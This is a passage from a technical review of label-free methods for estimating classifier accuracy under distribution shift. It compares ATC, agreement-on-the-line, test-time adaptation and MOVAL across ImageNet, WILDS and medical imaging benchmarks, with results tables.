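Scores that do well on one task usually do well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between their average results on the two. But a high R squared for one model doesn't ensure a useful ranking of many. Mean energy explains 77% of the variation in accuracy for one model, yet its average rho over the ImageNet pool is only 0.29. Energy depends on the size of the logits, which can vary between networks for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Tu and colleagues suspected the same cause when they calculated SoftmaxCorr from logits instead of probabilities and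 found no clear correlation with accuracy.

Deng and colleagues conclude that scores combining confidence with the spread of predictions are the most reliable, and that the nuclear norm is the best of them. For ranking models, its lead over ATC depends on two of the 13 target sets. One is CIFAR-10 with severe noise, where the nuclear norm has a rho of 0.94 and ATC 0.22. The other is Camelyon17, where they have 0.77 and 0.11. On the remaining 11 sets, ATC averages 0.92 and the nuclear norm 0.90. The nuclear norm's real advantage is therefore that it avoids ATC's worst failures, and not that it usually ranks models better. (The true gap on Camelyon17 is uncertain. Tu and colleagues give ATC's rho as −0.111 for what appears to be the same pool of 45 models, so one of the two papers probably has the wrong sign.)

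These results look very different from those in ODP-Bench, where the nuclear norm is effective on only 7 of 29 sets. We can compare the two studies directly on the eight target sets of object images that appear in both: CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and five variants of ImageNet.

| Method | ODP-Bench: 109 ImageNet and 57 CIFAR-10 models | The 2025 study: 270 ImageNet and 65 CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|
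| ATC | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| COT | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| DoC | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| MaNo | 0.39 | 0.79 |

*Average rho over the eight shared target sets.*

ATC is the best of these five methods in both studies, and MaNo the worst. The studies disagree mainly on how high the correlations are. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm has a rho of 0.26 in ODP-Bench and 0.94 in the 2025 study, although the formula and the source of the images are the same. The most likely cause is the difference in the pools of models. A pool that ranges from weak to very strong models is easier to rank than one in which most models have similar accuracy, and a pool whose best models are less confident is especially hard for the nuclear norm. For DoC, the difference in definition probably contributes too, since Deng and colleagues do add the source accuracy.

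On CIFAR-10, repeated seeds may also lower the correlations in ODP-Bench. The three copies of each architecture probably differ so little in accuracy that their measured order on the roughly 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 is mostly chance. This may be why no method exceeds 0.85 there, while ATC reaches 0.99 in the 2025 study. (That figure needs some caution, because four of the 12 scores have exactly the same rho on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which suggests that some values were copied from one row to the other.)

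## Whether the results hold across architectures, pretraining and severity

The pools of models used in two studies may differ in architecture, pretraining and range of accuracy all at once, so if the results disagree, it is unclear which difference is responsible. Several experiments try to change one factor at a time, but another usually changes with it.

### Architecture

Garg and colleagues' main results come from DenseNet121. They repeated most of their image experiments with a second network, ResNet18 for CIFAR and ResNet50 for the others, and report the results in the appendix. The target sets and training procedures were the same.

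| Target sets | AC: DenseNet | AC: ResNet | GDE: DenseNet | GDE: ResNet | ATC-NE: DenseNet | ATC-NE: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.91 | 6.23 | 5.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| FMoW | 12.84 | 5.03 | 5.74 | 5.08 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| RxRx1 | 4.84 | 5.21 | 6.03 | 6.82 | 4.47 | 5.63 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 21.64 | 22.96 | 20.61 | 25.26 | 6.63 | 9.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 26.77 | 29.56 | 27.70 | 18.26 | 15.69 |
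| Average of all 17 groups | 14.2 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

*MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling. The averages are calculated from the individual results.*

The choice of network matters much less than the choice of data. With either network, ATC-NE's error ranges from under 1 point to more than 15 depending on the data, while switching networks changes it by at most 3.3 points. One of the two versions of ATC has the lowest error in all 17 groups with both networks, although on RxRx1 with ResNet50 its lead over AC is only 0.01 points.

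AC's error depends more on the architecture, especially without temperature scaling. On RxRx1, its unscaled error is 7.90 points with DenseNet121 and 21.05 with ResNet50. Temperature scaling brings both close to 5.

Both networks are convolutional, so this experiment can't show whether the results extend to transformers. Yu and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on the four styles of PACS. Most methods ranked the ViT-B/16 models less accurately than the ResNet-50 models, but ATC did not. They plot these results without giving the values. They conclude that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict, and that confidence-based methods are worth exploring for these models.

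Two architectures on one data set can't support a general claim about model size. ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-50, but it is also a different kind of network, and its pretrained weights come from different training runs. One of the three sets of weights also comes from a different version of the pretraining method.

The number of independent models is also small. Each architecture has 15 models for each held-out style, from three sets of pretrained weights and five random seeds. If the three sets lead to clearly different accuracies, a score that ranks the sets correctly but orders the five seeds within each set at random gets a rho of about 0.89. Swapping two neighbouring sets lowers rho to about 0.45. A few such swaps could explain why a method does worse on one architecture. Comparing several sizes of the same architecture, each with many different starting weights, would be a better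 test of the effect of size.

### Pretraining

The same PACS models also differed in pretraining. Their starting weights came from supervised training on labelled ImageNet images, from CLIP, or from MoCo, which trains a network without labels to match two altered versions of the same image. Yu and colleagues found that ATC, NI and COTT ranked models best with CLIP weights, less well with MoCo weights and worst with supervised weights. Agreement, by contrast, did best with supervised weights.

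They suggest that MoCo and CLIP make networks less overconfident because neither method trains directly on class labels. They don't report the models' calibration, but less overconfidence could help ATC and COTT, which depend on confidence. CLIP also learned from many more images than the other two, so comparing it with MoCo doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

They suggest that disagreement between models matches the models' error better with supervised weights. This may be true, but their results on RxRx1 show that agreement can rank models very well even when calibration is poor.

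The small number of independent models is an even greater problem here. If the analysis pooled both architectures, each pretraining method has only ten models per held-out style, five from each architecture. Where one architecture is clearly more accurate, a score that orders the seeds at random gets a rho of about 0.76 if it ranks the two architectures correctly and about −0.76 if it reverses them. A single comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 can decide the result for a style, so the trend from supervised weights to CLIP needs confirmation with a larger pool of models.

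Garg and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results use networks trained from scratch. When they started DenseNet121 from ImageNet weights instead, ATC's estimates followed the true accuracy about as well. They show this in one scatter plot without error values. The result suggests that ATC doesn't depend on training from scratch, but the test covers only supervised pretraining and one data set.

### Agreement after fine-tuning one model

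Pretraining poses a particular problem for agreement-based methods. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, and train it a little further for their task. Networks that start from the same weights and change only slightly may make the same mistakes.

ALine, Baek and colleagues' method, can fail in this case because it works only if agreement between networks follows the same line as accuracy. Suppose several networks have 90% accuracy on source data and 60% on target data, but each pair agrees on 92% of source inputs and 88% of target inputs. A line fitted to such pairs would predict only a small drop in accuracy.

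Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested how to make fine-tuned models different enough. For images, they used linear probing, which keeps a CLIP model's features fixed and trains only a final layer, called the head. For text, they updated all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. They varied one source of randomness at a time, either the head's random starting values, the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data they used. In each case, they also varied the length of the runs to produce a range of accuracies.

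| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 corruptions | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of the training data | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Choice of training data | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

*Mean error of ALine-D, as a percentage of the true performance. In SQuAD, a model marks the answer to a question in a passage, and the target passages come from Amazon reviews or Reddit. In MNLI and SNLI, it judges how two sentences are logically related.*

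These are relative errors, not percentage points. An estimate of 44% for a classifier with 40% accuracy is off by 4 points, but its relative error is 10%.

Random heads gave the lowest error on all four shifts. With the other two sources of randomness, the models agreed too much on target data, so the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal, where target agreement equals source agreement. Saxena and colleagues have no theory for why the head matters so much. A plausible explanation for linear probing is that the training data leave some directions in the feature space almost unconstrained, so the head keeps its random starting values there. This hardly affects predictions on source data, but shifted inputs may vary in those directions, which would make the models disagree.

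The learning rate, or the size of each training step, also differed in some experiments. For instance, when OPT-125M was trained on 10% of the SQuAD data, its learning rate was ten times as high as in the runs on all the data. Saxena and colleagues report that random heads also worked best across other learning rates and batch sizes, so the difference in learning rate probably doesn't explain the main result.

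The advantage of random heads shrinks as the rest of the network changes more, so a developer needs to pay most attention to the head when fine-tuning is light. When all of CLIP's weights were updated, the error on the CIFAR-10 corruptions was 29% with random heads, 34% with random subsets and 70% with random data order. For a ResNet18 trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any of the three brought the two lines together.

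GDE requires disagreement to equal error, but random heads don't make the two equal. On FMoW's satellite images, using agreement directly as the accuracy estimate gave an average relative error of 141%, compared with 7% for ALine-S.

The experiments also weaken an earlier conclusion that agreement follows the accuracy line only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues had found that agreement didn't follow the line for linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but it does for linear classifiers with random heads that take CLIP features as inputs.

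Developers can also combine models fine-tuned from different foundation models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, and all of them followed nearly the same accuracy and agreement lines. This may not work for images, because earlier studies found that vision models with different pretraining data can have different target accuracies at the same source accuracy. Fine-tuning also matters, since source and target performance were only weakly related when Saxena and colleagues tested checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B without fine-tuning them.

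They then compared ALine with other estimators on shifts where the agreement line had an R squared above 0.95.

| Target set | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 2.60 | 5.36 | 16.95 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.43 | 8.44 | 3.02 | 8.43 | 22.21 |
| FMoW | 7.29 | 14.26 | 12.17 | 8.76 | 141.31 |
| OfficeHome, product images | 11.78 | 14.64 | 84.18 | 75.44 | 39.88 |
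| SQuAD to Reddit | 3.48 | 3.61 | 19.06 | 9.18 | 26.56 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 2.10 | 2.90 | 6.30 | 8.40 | 2.50 |

*Mean error as a percentage of the true performance.*

ALine-S is more accurate than every other kind of estimator on 13 of the 16 shifts, and its advantage is largest on OfficeHome and question answering. For each confidence-based method, Saxena and colleagues used the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, which gave those methods some advantage. However, these methods were not designed for question answering, where a model must choose both the first and the last word of an answer.

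The shifts left out of this comparison give a different result. On each of ten corruption sets with a poorly fitting agreement line, ATC was more accurate than both versions of ALine. For the four ImageNet corruptions among them, ATC's relative error was between 13% and 17%, compared with 47% to 72% for ALine-S. Leaving these sets out is reasonable, because a developer can also check how well the line fits, but ALine's low errors apply only to shifts that pass this check. A developer whose models fail it could use ATC instead.

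### Training for robustness

Most models in these comparisons had ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the source data. Yu and colleagues also trained PACS models with four methods that aim to make networks more robust. RSC hides the features a network relies on most during training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps, and CORAL makes the features of different image styles in the training data more alike.

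| Training method | Mean rho, as printed | Mean rho, MDE reversed | ATC | Agreement | NI | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.553 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| RSC | 0.595 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.534 | 0.785 |
| Mixup | 0.620 | 0.757 | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.831 |
| SWAD | 0.569 | 0.695 | 0.698 | 0.856 | 0.778 | 0.605 | 0.704 |
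| CORAL | 0.569 | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.599 | 0.770 |

*The first two columns of results are averages over all ten methods in ODP-Bench. The second is calculated from the individual results.*

As printed, the mean rho is slightly higher with all four robust training methods (SWAD, CORAL, RSC and Mixup) than with ordinary training. Yu and colleagues suggest that robust training narrows the gap between source and target performance, which makes accuracy easier to predict. But MDE has a negative rho in every row. If its sign is reversed, the mean is still higher with RSC and Mixup than with ordinary training, but slightly lower with SWAD and CORAL.

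COT and COTT improve with all four training methods, while agreement and NI get worse with all four. The largest single gain is COT's, from 0.498 to 0.804 with Mixup. This may be because training on blended labels makes a network less overconfident, but it may also have changed how widely the models' accuracies were spread. Agreement and NI were the two best methods under ordinary training and already ranked the models well, so a developer who uses either has no reason to change the training method to improve the estimates.

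### Adapting the network to the target data

Test-time adaptation changes a network after training by adjusting it to unlabelled target inputs as they arrive, usually to raise its accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that adaptation also strengthens the linear relations that ALine depends on. They tested seven adaptation methods on nine shifts with more than 30 architectures.

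Many of these methods adjust batch normalisation layers, which standardise a network's internal features with means and variances stored during training. A shift such as heavy noise changes the features, so the stored values no longer match them. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, recomputes these values from target inputs. Another, TENT, also adjusts the scale and offset of these layers to make the network's predictions more certain.

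Before adaptation, source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly on the hardest shifts. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, networks with 92% to 95% source accuracy had target accuracies between 10% and 50%. R squared was 0.18 for one of the two lines and 0.39 for the other, and adapting the networks with TENT raised both to about 1. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, TENT raised R squared from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

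| Target sets | Classifier error: before | Classifier error: after | ALine-D: before | ALine-D: after | ATC: before | ATC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 31.38 | 15.43 | 5.87 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100 corruptions | 59.04 | 41.11 | 7.22 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet corruptions | 80.41 | 56.58 | 5.95 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 34.07 | 14.37 | 13.46 | 2.27 | 14.91 | 3.00 |
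| iWildCam | 50.27 | 47.39 | 2.82 | 2.96 | 7.12 | 5.44 |

*Results before and after adaptation with TENT. The first two columns of results give the share of wrong predictions in percent, and the others give the MAE of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.*

Adaptation made ALine-D's estimates much more accurate on the CIFAR corruptions and Camelyon17, slightly more accurate on the ImageNet corruptions, and no more accurate on iWildCam. But with BN_Adapt, its error on the ImageNet corruptions rose slightly, to 6.09 points. Adaptation made ATC less accurate on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet corruptions.

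These estimates are for the adapted networks, so they don't help a hospital that has approval for one fixed classifier. A developer who already plans to use adaptation also gets more reliable estimates. ALine needs some source data during adaptation, because adapting the network also changes its accuracy and agreement on source data, but Kim and colleagues found that 5% of the source data gave nearly the same estimates as all of it.

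They explain the result with a simple model that goes back to John Miller and colleagues. Suppose the features of two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the fraction inside the brackets changes by a factor of α/γ for every classifier. On the probit scale, all classifiers therefore lie on one straight line with slope α/γ. If the means shrink to 90% and the spread grows to 120%, the slope is 0.75. A classifier with 95% source accuracy, or 1.645 on the probit scale, would have a target accuracy of about 89%.

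The linear relationship no longer holds if the shift also changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, because this affects some classifiers more than others. For the noisy CIFAR-10 images, Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the means and covariances of source and target features just before the last layer. A similarity of 1 means that the directions or shapes match exactly. BN_Adapt raised the average similarity from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The model predicts a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758. This is good evidence for the explanation on this shift, although the model covers only accuracy and doesn't explain why agreement follows the same line.

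The explanation also fits what happened when they changed the normalisation layers. The next table gives R squared on the same noisy images.

| Networks | Accuracy line | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalisation | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted with BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, standardises each input separately and stores no statistics from the training data, so adaptation has no stored values to correct. Networks with layer normalisation did start with a better fit than those with batch normalisation. Kim and colleagues found that a method designed for vision transformers strengthened the lines less consistently. T3A, which adapts only the last layer, reached an R squared of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement.

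The table also shows that ALine's reliability check can mislead. With layer normalisation, the R squared is 0.86 for agreement but only 0.56 for accuracy, so a developer who sees a fairly good agreement line could trust unreliable estimates. These networks would have failed the 0.95 cut-off that Saxena and colleagues used.

Adaptation methods have settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that developers must tune without target labels. Kim and colleagues found that versions of a network with different settings often lie on the same line, so they picked the version with the highest source accuracy. On average, its target accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the best version on the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 4.0 points below on the ImageNet corruptions. The largest loss was 9.7 points, when they tuned the learning rate on ImageNet, because networks with very low learning rates didn't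 follow the line. Using the information maximisation score instead reduced the average loss on the ImageNet corruptions to 1.1 points, but lost 23.5 points on Camelyon17.

### Severity

Synthetic corruptions allow the cleanest test of severity, because the images, labels and models stay the same while the corruption gets stronger. Yu and colleagues ran this test for NI on ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C. The rank correlation between the models' NI scores and their accuracies fell as severity increased from the mildest level to the most severe.

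They don't say why. Severe corruption may make networks predict a few classes for almost every image, which could make NI unreliable, as may have happened on Camelyon17. A simpler possibility is that most models do badly on very noisy images and end up with similar accuracies, which are harder to rank. Plotting the accuracies at each severity level would help separate these explanations.

The result also covers only one method and one kind of shift. NICO++ and ObjectNet differ greatly from their source data, yet most methods rank models well on both. The size of a shift alone therefore doesn't determine how well an estimator works.

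Garg and colleagues also varied severity, in a simulation of the artificial case for which they had proved that ATC works. They changed how often the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class in the target data. ATC's estimates stayed accurate throughout, while AC, DoC and GDE failed because the classifier was poorly calibrated. IM's result depended on how they divided the confidences into bins. Its estimates were wrong with 100 bins that held equal numbers of inputs, but it recovered the true accuracy with more than five bins of equal width. A developer who uses IM would have to choose how to bin the confidences without knowing which choice is right.

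### Single classes and misleading clues

In the simulation, ATC works well despite a spurious feature, but most methods rank models badly on the worst subgroups in ODP-Bench. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, because the methods ranked models about as well within single PACS categories, on average, as on the whole data set.

The methods differed in ways the averages don't show. ATC and DoC ranked models better within each of the seven categories than on PACS as a whole. ATC's rho was 0.708 on the full data and 0.737 to 0.878 within categories. MaNo did worse in six of the seven, and agreement fell from 0.909 to 0.677 in one of them. Restricting the target to a single class therefore hurts some methods, but it doesn't produce the strongly negative correlations found on chest X-rays.

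The pools of models are unlikely to explain the contrast, because the PACS and subgroup models come from the same two architectures, pretraining methods and numbers of seeds. The number of classes might explain it, since PACS has seven and all three subgroup data sets have two. Suppose two networks make independent mistakes and each correctly classifies 40% of a target set whose inputs all belong to one class. In a two-class task, they agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the inputs. If each were 10% accurate, they would agree on 82%, so agreement would rank the less accurate networks higher. In a seven-class task with mistakes spread evenly over the six wrong classes, the same drop in accuracy would lower agreement from 22% to 14.5%.

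A misleading clue could push accuracy below 50%, so the two explanations are compatible. Testing them separately would require a task with many classes and a strong misleading clue, or a two-class task in which accuracy falls below 50% for another reason.

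## Tests on medical, wildlife and class-imbalanced data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but data from hospitals and wildlife cameras are rarely so balanced. For example, one collection of skin images used in the tests below contains 4,331 ordinary moles and 34 melanomas. A classifier that labels every image a mole would be 99% accurate and miss every melanoma, so a doctor would learn very little from even an exact estimate of its accuracy. Rare classes also make accuracy harder to estimate, because the source validation data contain few examples of them.

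### Discounting inputs far from the training data

A network can be confident about an input that is unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore add a distance check to existing estimators. For each target input x, the check takes the features f(x) from the layer before the logits, finds the 25 training inputs n₁ to n₂₅ with the closest features, and averages the distances:

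d(x) = (1/25) Σ ‖f(x) − f(n_k)‖.

The cut-off is the 99th percentile of this average on the source validation data. ATC with the check counts a prediction as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and the input's distance is below the cut-off. If 800 of 1,000 target inputs are above the threshold but 150 of those are too far away, the estimate falls from 80% to 65%. GDE with the check counts a prediction as correct only if two networks agree on it and the input is close enough.

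The check can only lower an estimate, which often helps because ATC tends to overestimate accuracy under shift. Without a shift, the check rejects only about 1% of inputs, so it lowers the estimate by at most about one percentage point.

Some classes vary more than others, so Roschewitz and Glocker also compute a separate cut-off for each class and apply the one for the predicted class. Classes with fewer than 20 validation inputs use the common cut-off. The table gives results for this version on all 13 tasks, with three target sets for ImageNet. In two of the tasks, networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) are tested on photographed house numbers, and networks trained on nine kinds of tissue image (PathMNIST) are tested on images from another site. The comparison includes 259 pretrained networks for ImageNet, 18 for each BREEDS task and 30 for each of the other tasks.

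| Target data | DoC | COT | ATC | ATC with check | GDE | GDE with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.94 | 5.70 | 1.90 | 0.64 | – | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.26 | 4.62 | 6.05 | 3.28 | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | 38.66 | 31.73 | 26.81 | 17.95 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 2.73 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 4.73 | 4.19 |
| Entity-13 | 13.55 | 12.78 | 8.96 | 8.15 | 12.62 | 11.78 |
| Entity-30 | 17.75 | 15.45 | 12.31 | 11.31 | 16.57 | 15.67 |
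| Living-17 | 21.08 | 18.95 | 17.98 | 14.45 | 19.92 | 16.60 |
| Nonliving-26 | 24.31 | 21.38 | 16.71 | 14.53 | 23.49 | 21.26 |
| House numbers | 61.41 | 15.17 | 49.52 | 15.96 | 34.63 | 15.63 |
| PACS, trained on photos | 55.38 | 12.61 | 45.98 | 26.21 | 42.41 | 27.76 |
| PathMNIST | 3.68 | 9.90 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 2.81 | 1.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 7.57 | 3.07 | 6.86 | 4.71 | 4.96 | 3.62 |
| FMoW | 3.54 | 2.04 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 9.39 | 8.56 |
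| RxRx1 | 7.47 | 2.36 | 6.02 | 3.86 | 9.14 | 7.78 |
| iWildCam | 8.14 | 7.72 | 7.15 | 9.13 | 6.44 | 5.93 |

*MAE in percentage points, averaged over networks and target sets. The BREEDS rows (Entity-13 to Nonliving-26) use new subgroups.*

The check lowers ATC's error on 12 of the 13 tasks, with a median reduction of 30%. It also lowers GDE's error on all 12 tasks where Roschewitz and Glocker tested it, with a median reduction of 13%. The GDE gain on iWildCam is not statistically significant. The gains are largest on house numbers and PACS, where ATC alone is off by more than 45 points. On new subgroups the check lowers ATC's error by only 0.8 to 3.5 points, perhaps because the features of an unfamiliar dog breed are still close to those of familiar breeds.

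On iWildCam, the check raises ATC's error from 7.15 to 9.13 points. Some of the 182 species are missing from the validation data, so the cut-offs don't reflect how much ordinary photos vary. Since the check can only lower an estimate, the larger error suggests it rejected too many photos that the networks classified correctly.

Another refinement, which gives each class its own temperature and ATC threshold, also works less well when validation data is scarce. It lowers ATC's error on iWildCam to 5.39 points, but raises it from 6.02 to 8.87 on RxRx1, where many classes have only a few validation images. Adding the distance check to this refinement increases the error on both datasets, to 6.95 points on iWildCam and 9.62 on RxRx1, and slightly increases it on FMoW, from 1.36 to 1.58.

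The methods rank differently on field data than on the ImageNet variants. ATC with the check has the lowest error on all three ImageNet sets. On the four WILDS sets, it is the best single-model method only on FMoW, while COT is best on Camelyon17 and RxRx1, and plain ATC is best on iWildCam. However, COT isn't a safe choice for medical images in general. On PathMNIST it has the highest error in the table, possibly because the two sites have different proportions of tissue types. ATC beats DoC in every row, but no other part of the order is consistent.

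In Roschewitz and Glocker's own results on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, GDE with the check has a lower error than ATC with the check. This contradicts their claim that their single-model estimates are systematically better than those based on agreement. GDE is therefore worth considering for such data if a developer can train a second model. Computing time may also matter, since a COT estimate for one large ImageNet network took more than 3,500 seconds on their processor, compared with 300 seconds for ATC with the check.

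### Calibrating each class separately

A single threshold can give the right overall accuracy on source data while hiding poor performance on a rare class. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 validation images benign and 100 malignant. It is right on 855 of the benign predictions (95%) but only 50 of the malignant ones (50%), so its overall accuracy is 90.5%. ATC then sets its threshold so that 95 images, the same as the number of errors, fall below it. If 85 of these are benign predictions and 10 are malignant ones, ATC's overall estimate is right, but it implies about 90% accuracy on each kind of prediction.

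The error appears when the mix of benign and malignant predictions changes. A new clinic might see more cancer, so that the classifier labels 400 of 1,000 images malignant. If 90% of each kind of prediction is above the threshold, ATC still estimates 90% accuracy. But if the classifier is still right on 95% of its benign predictions and 50% of its malignant ones, its true accuracy is 77%. Separate thresholds for benign and malignant predictions would give the correct estimate.

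Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, apply this idea to temperature scaling, DoC and ATC. (This is not the group that proposed FRAP.) Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate temperature, correction or threshold for each predicted class. They report that networks trained on unbalanced data are usually overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, so a single threshold often underestimates the accuracy of rare-class predictions, unlike in the example.

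MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. If p(x) is the calibrated probability that image x is malignant, then

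estimated sensitivity = (sum of p(x) over images labelled malignant) / (sum of p(x) over all images).

In the example, the 100 malignant predictions have a calibrated cancer probability of 0.5 and should include 50 cancers. The 900 benign predictions have a cancer probability of 0.05 and should include another 45. The estimated sensitivity is 50/95, or 53%, so the classifier misses almost half the cancers despite its accuracy of 90.5%. MOVAL fits its parameters separately for each measure, since the parameters that work best for accuracy may not work best for sensitivity.

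### How well MOVAL works on classification

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks with 449 shifts, of which 421 are synthetic and only 28 are data from other hospitals, collections or scanners. They report 6,572 test settings, which overstates the variety of the data. They count each shift once for each of five measures, and the rest of the total comes from repeating tests with other training methods or less validation data.

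Three of the tasks involve classification. Two train on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest, and test on corrupted images. The third trains on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven classes, and tests on seven other collections. The next table compares ordinary estimators with a class-wise version of ATC and with MOVAL's ensemble, which averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators.

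| Data and measure | Mean confidence | Temperature scaling | DoC | ATC | Scaled ATC | Scaled ATC, class-wise | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, accuracy | 20.8 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Skin, F1 | 52.6 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Skin, sensitivity | 44.4 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Skin, AUC | 20.2 | 17.0 | 16.1 | – | – | – | 14.7 |
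| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 32.6 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, F1 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, sensitivity | 32.3 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AUC | 6.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 46.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, sensitivity | 41.6 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

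*MAE in percentage points. All columns except the last use the largest class probability as the confidence. F1, sensitivity and AUC errors are averages over classes.*

As on the ImageNet variants, ATC's estimates are closer than DoC's, both for accuracy and for the other measures that ATC can estimate. Most of MOVAL's gain in accuracy estimation comes from the class-wise thresholds. Averaged over the three tasks, the error is 4.9 points for scaled ATC with a common threshold, 3.2 with class-wise thresholds and 3.1 for the ensemble.

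Li and colleagues claim that MOVAL reduces the estimation error by 43% in "real-world classification tasks". The figure matches only one result, the fall from 6.9 to 3.9 points for accuracy on skin lesions. On the same images, the ensemble's error is lower than scaled ATC's by 27% for F1 and by only 3% for sensitivity. The 43% also depends on the baseline. ATC-NE, the entropy version of ATC, has an error of 5.5 points after scaling, so the improvement over it is 29%.

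An error of 3.9 points in estimated accuracy may be small enough to base a decision on, but an error of 23 points in sensitivity is too large. Part of the sensitivity error comes from the test data, because some collections have very few images of the rarest classes. One has only two images of dermatofibromas, a benign growth, so the measured sensitivity for this class can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The reported error weights every class in a collection equally, so those two images count as much as the collection's 408 images of moles.

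Class-wise calibration also doesn't fully correct for a large change in class proportions. When Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks only on images from the two rarest classes, separate thresholds lowered scaled ATC's error from 21.5 to 14.3 points, which is still about five times the error on the full set.

The MOVAL ensemble can estimate accuracy less well than ordinary ATC when a classifier is trained with a method meant to help with rare classes. One such method requires a larger margin between the logits for rare classes than for common ones. On CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, the ensemble's error in estimating accuracy was 12.4 points, compared with 4.5 for ordinary ATC. Sharing parameters between classes of similar frequency, which Li and colleagues recommend in this case, lowered the ensemble's error only to 11.5. MOVAL still estimated F1 better than ordinary ATC did,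 with an error of 11.5 points compared with 22.0.

### Segmentation of medical scans

In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example to mark a tumour. Accuracy is nearly useless here because most pixels are background. The F1 score ignores correctly labelled background and measures how well the marked area overlaps with the true one. On brain scans from other scanners, mean confidence estimates the accuracy of a lesion-marking network to within 0.2 points, but its estimate of the F1 score is off by 51.8 points.

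Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on magnetic resonance scans of the heart, the prostate and brain lesions left by strokes. The synthetic shifts include changes in position, brightness and noise, and the natural ones come from other scanners or hospitals.

| Target scans | Mean confidence | Temperature scaling | DoC | ATC | ATC, class-wise | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, synthetic | 17.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
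| Heart, natural | 15.9 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
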